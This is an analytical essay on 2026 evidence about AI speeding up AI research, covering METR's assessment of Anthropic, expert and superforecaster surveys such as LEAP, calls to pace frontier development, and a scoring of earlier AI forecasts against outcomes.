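Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures show that engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of writing it by hand, but they don't measure how much sooner the company finishes its research.

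Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they submit. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, later used a figure for the second quarter, when Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The later 45-fold figure makes it harder to believe that each line was worth as much, since research at Anthropic surely did not become several times faster from one quarter to the next.

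The other prominent figure measures research more directly. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This steep rise is strong evidence that automation is spreading. But 26% is not the f in Amdahl's law, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and the work it leads is not necessarily faster. The 1.3x illustration is therefore neither an estimate of Anthropic's speedup nor an upper limit on it.

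Surveys rely on people's own estimates of the speed-up, which the 2025 trial showed can be wrong. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3x but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Anthropic employees' estimates for coding averaged 4x in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was little use for judging risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

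The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. This fits the failures in the research tests and suggests that AI can speed up a research team a good deal before it can replace one.

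The estimate has a wide margin of error. It fell to 1.4x when METR included other developers' models, and it covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80% figure.

Whether the acceleration will continue is even less certain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The company said in its filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had, and that if the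 acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of pace gives two years of progress per year, but only repeated measurements could show whether further doublings will follow.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how automated research would affect the pace of progress. It covered 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

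A threefold acceleration would be hard to achieve. Starting from Bengio's rate of 12x a year, effective compute would have to grow more than 1,700-fold a year for two years. The doubling of pace that METR estimated for Anthropic would mean 144-fold growth a year.

The participants also gave forecasts assuming AI had reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5%. Neither group thought that beating humans on *RE-Bench* would be very informative, as many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. The two groups therefore largely agreed that success on open-ended projects was the evidence that would matter, and agents failed at that kind of work in 2026.

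The specialists and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The specialists' median probability was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. The survey had just 18 participants, so its percentages are only suggestive, and it predates the acceleration that METR measured.

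The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating AI research within a few years. In its 2026 revision, the group judged that events were unfolding at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and it moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Its main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to predict when this milestone would arrive from time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

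Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, started from a speed-up of 2x and placed the Automated Coder at 20x. The gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. He assumed each doubling would take five months, for a total of about 21 months. Starting from 1.2x, the top of the range from METR's follow-up trial, would add about a year. A doubling time of ten months would add nearly two years. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how fast the speed-up is growing, and the evidence for that comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys.

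The group did not agree on a date. One member lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown errors. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. METR's assessment came out after this revision, and Mowshowitz read it as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

### Calls to slow development

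In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a deliberate pace, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They have direct knowledge of the technology, but the letter presents no data, and they acknowledge that the size of any acceleration is hard to predict.

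Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with a plan that included giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would limit this feedback loop to about four such steps a year, however fast the research became.

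OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing in September and said that safety measures were worth a considerable loss of speed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Such rules could favour companies that already have strong models and can afford to comply. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed, and Amodei acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

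## Evidence from expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Most of the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 run or work for AI companies. Surveys show whether specialists elsewhere also expect very fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts drawn from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most questions have a fixed date and exact rules for settling the answer, and more accurate participants earn more. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

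Fewer than a tenth of the experts on the institute's sampling lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists, and the main results did not change. But reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a strong interest in AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's own slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

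| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Beats or equals every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Makes fast but incremental advances with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
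| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would take with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do the same in any American home at human speed | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Murphy and colleagues asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for AI at that time. The average expert expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", leaving about half for "moderate".

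The institute first presented these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of a panel would vote for each option. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks "rapid" could win. After the writer titotal explained the error in detail, the institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected figures show that experts expected opinion to be divided in 2030, but not how likely they thought rapid progress was.

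The institute's summaries drew another complaint in 2026, from Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that a blog post about a February survey had dropped the nuance of the full report.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau close to current levels, but the best agents of 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An expert who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow", because the question asks only for the best match. But a lowest option that already includes robots that make coffee may lead respondents to treat that much progress as the minimum.

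The scenarios also combine skills that can improve at very different speeds. The mathematical proofs of 2026 go far beyond the research described in the slow scenario, but they are not evidence that a robot can load a dishwasher. The panellists who vote in 2030 may have to choose a single scenario even if AI matches different scenarios in different rows of the table.

### Where the experts disagree

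*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents gave a probability for each scenario. Economists on average gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely of the three.

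The economists look more sceptical than the LEAP panel, but the two results are not directly comparable because one is a probability and the other is a vote share. Their profession probably doesn't explain the difference either, since economists on the LEAP panel were not systematically more sceptical than AI company staff. When Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's four kinds of expert with each other, only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

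The disagreement is between individuals, and each individual is also unsure. Murphy and colleagues separated the two with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Across all the questions where the split could be calculated, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%. When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the experts gave a median answer of 18%. A quarter of them said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%, almost as wide as the range of the middle half of the panel's answers.

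Experts who agree about the pace of AI can also disagree about its effects. The economists expected American GDP to grow 2.5% a year until 2030. If AI progress was rapid, they expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, while the AI professionals expected 5.3%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. A modest GDP forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects slow technical progress.

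### How views moved in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP's eighth survey repeated one of its original questions, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people moved by less than a point, and 11% lowered their answer by more than a point. The survey closed four months before the first of the big mathematical proofs, so views may well have moved further since.

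The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as human labour and still qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

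The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

AI progress nearly matched the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 within three weeks of the survey opening. Panellists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by then. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

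Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That matches the long-run average but is clearly slower than the recent trend. Over the longer term, the median expert was in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, with an 80% horizon of eight hours arriving in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. Even at one doubling every seven months, it would arrive in autumn 2027.

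Later surveys asked experts what would follow from slow or rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey that ended in July, covers the benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. These answers explain why the pace matters so much to policymakers, but they aren't evidence of which pace is likely.

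### Scoring the forecasts

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar and the institute explained that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and that the rules encouraged them to be persuasive as well as accurate. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025, scoring 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The superforecasters had reportedly given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

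The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On this question the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

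The LEAP forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compares many of them with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert: 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
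| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems grouped into tiers by difficulty. The LEAP question covers Tiers 1 to 3, which range from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist, but not the harder Tier 4. Todd did not say which tiers the 94% covers, but compared it with forecasts for the LEAP question, so it probably covers the same three. If it also includes Tier 4, the score on the easier problems is presumably at least as high, so the median expert's forecast was more than four years too late in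 either case. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million reward. LEAP's question formally settles once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credits a solution to AI or to people who had substantial help from it. AI researchers had been even further off than the panel. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

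The programming result is less impressive than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as one reader of the institute's post pointed out. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. The earlier top models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. The forecast was too low on either figure, but on such a small test, a difference of a few problems can determine whether a forecast looks accurate.

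These misses are also not independent, because Olympiad gold, FrontierMath, the Millennium problems and LiveCodeBench all involve mathematics or programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Someone who underestimated reinforcement learning would have got all four wrong. The record is therefore strong evidence that forecasters misjudged AI on problems whose answers can be checked, but weaker evidence of a general bias.

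### Which forecasters came closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

The gap between superforecasters and experts was never large. Murphy and colleagues could not tell the two groups' answers apart in 69% of the forecasts they compared, though when the groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. By spring 2026 superforecasters had changed their forecasts more than the experts had, and they now gave earlier dates for AGI and the eight-hour horizon. The accuracy they were known for in geopolitics evidently didn't help them much with AI benchmarks in 2022, but they may have learned faster since.

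The conclusion about company leaders is less certain. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, an independent tracker, had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The tracker collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so some were bound to be wrong. Todd did not score the leaders on the same questions as everyone else, so their optimism can't be compared directly.

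Whether Amodei was right that AI would soon write 90% of code depends on whether the forecast is applied to Anthropic or to the whole software industry. One LEAP panellist called it "a fantastic dud" in 2025. By September 2026 it had come true at Anthropic, which fits Todd's rule for the company but not for the industry. In January 2025 Amodei made a larger prediction, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction has a year left to come true, and the median LEAP expert expects something similar about 25 years later than Amodei does.

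Todd attributes the errors mainly to the choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. Todd also misinterpreted benchmark scores. If scores grow exponentially while they are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has only just begun to solve a test may be close to solving much of it.

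### Benchmarks, the economy and acceleration

Forecasts about the wider economy have a better record so far. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. AI companies' revenue did grow faster than expected. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But AI companies can grow very quickly and still be small next to the American economy. Raising every forecast because the FrontierMath forecasts were too low would therefore make forecasts of GDP and employment less accurate, at least in the short run.

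LEAP's definition of AGI covers every office profession, including the open-ended work on which AI still lags, so the panel's four-year miss on mathematics problems doesn't carry over directly to its 2050 forecast for AGI. That miss is still a good reason to think 2050 is too late, especially as the same experts expected time horizons to grow more slowly than they ever had on average.

None of the forecasts in the table covered whether progress would accelerate. A forecaster who expected in 2025 that the pace since 2024 would continue would have beaten most of the panel, without assuming any feedback loop in AI research. The forecasting errors are therefore strong evidence against slow progress in mathematics and programming, but they give little evidence about whether progress will be rapid or extremely rapid. METR's pilot survey covered acceleration, but nobody can score those answers until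 2029 unless acceleration happens sooner.
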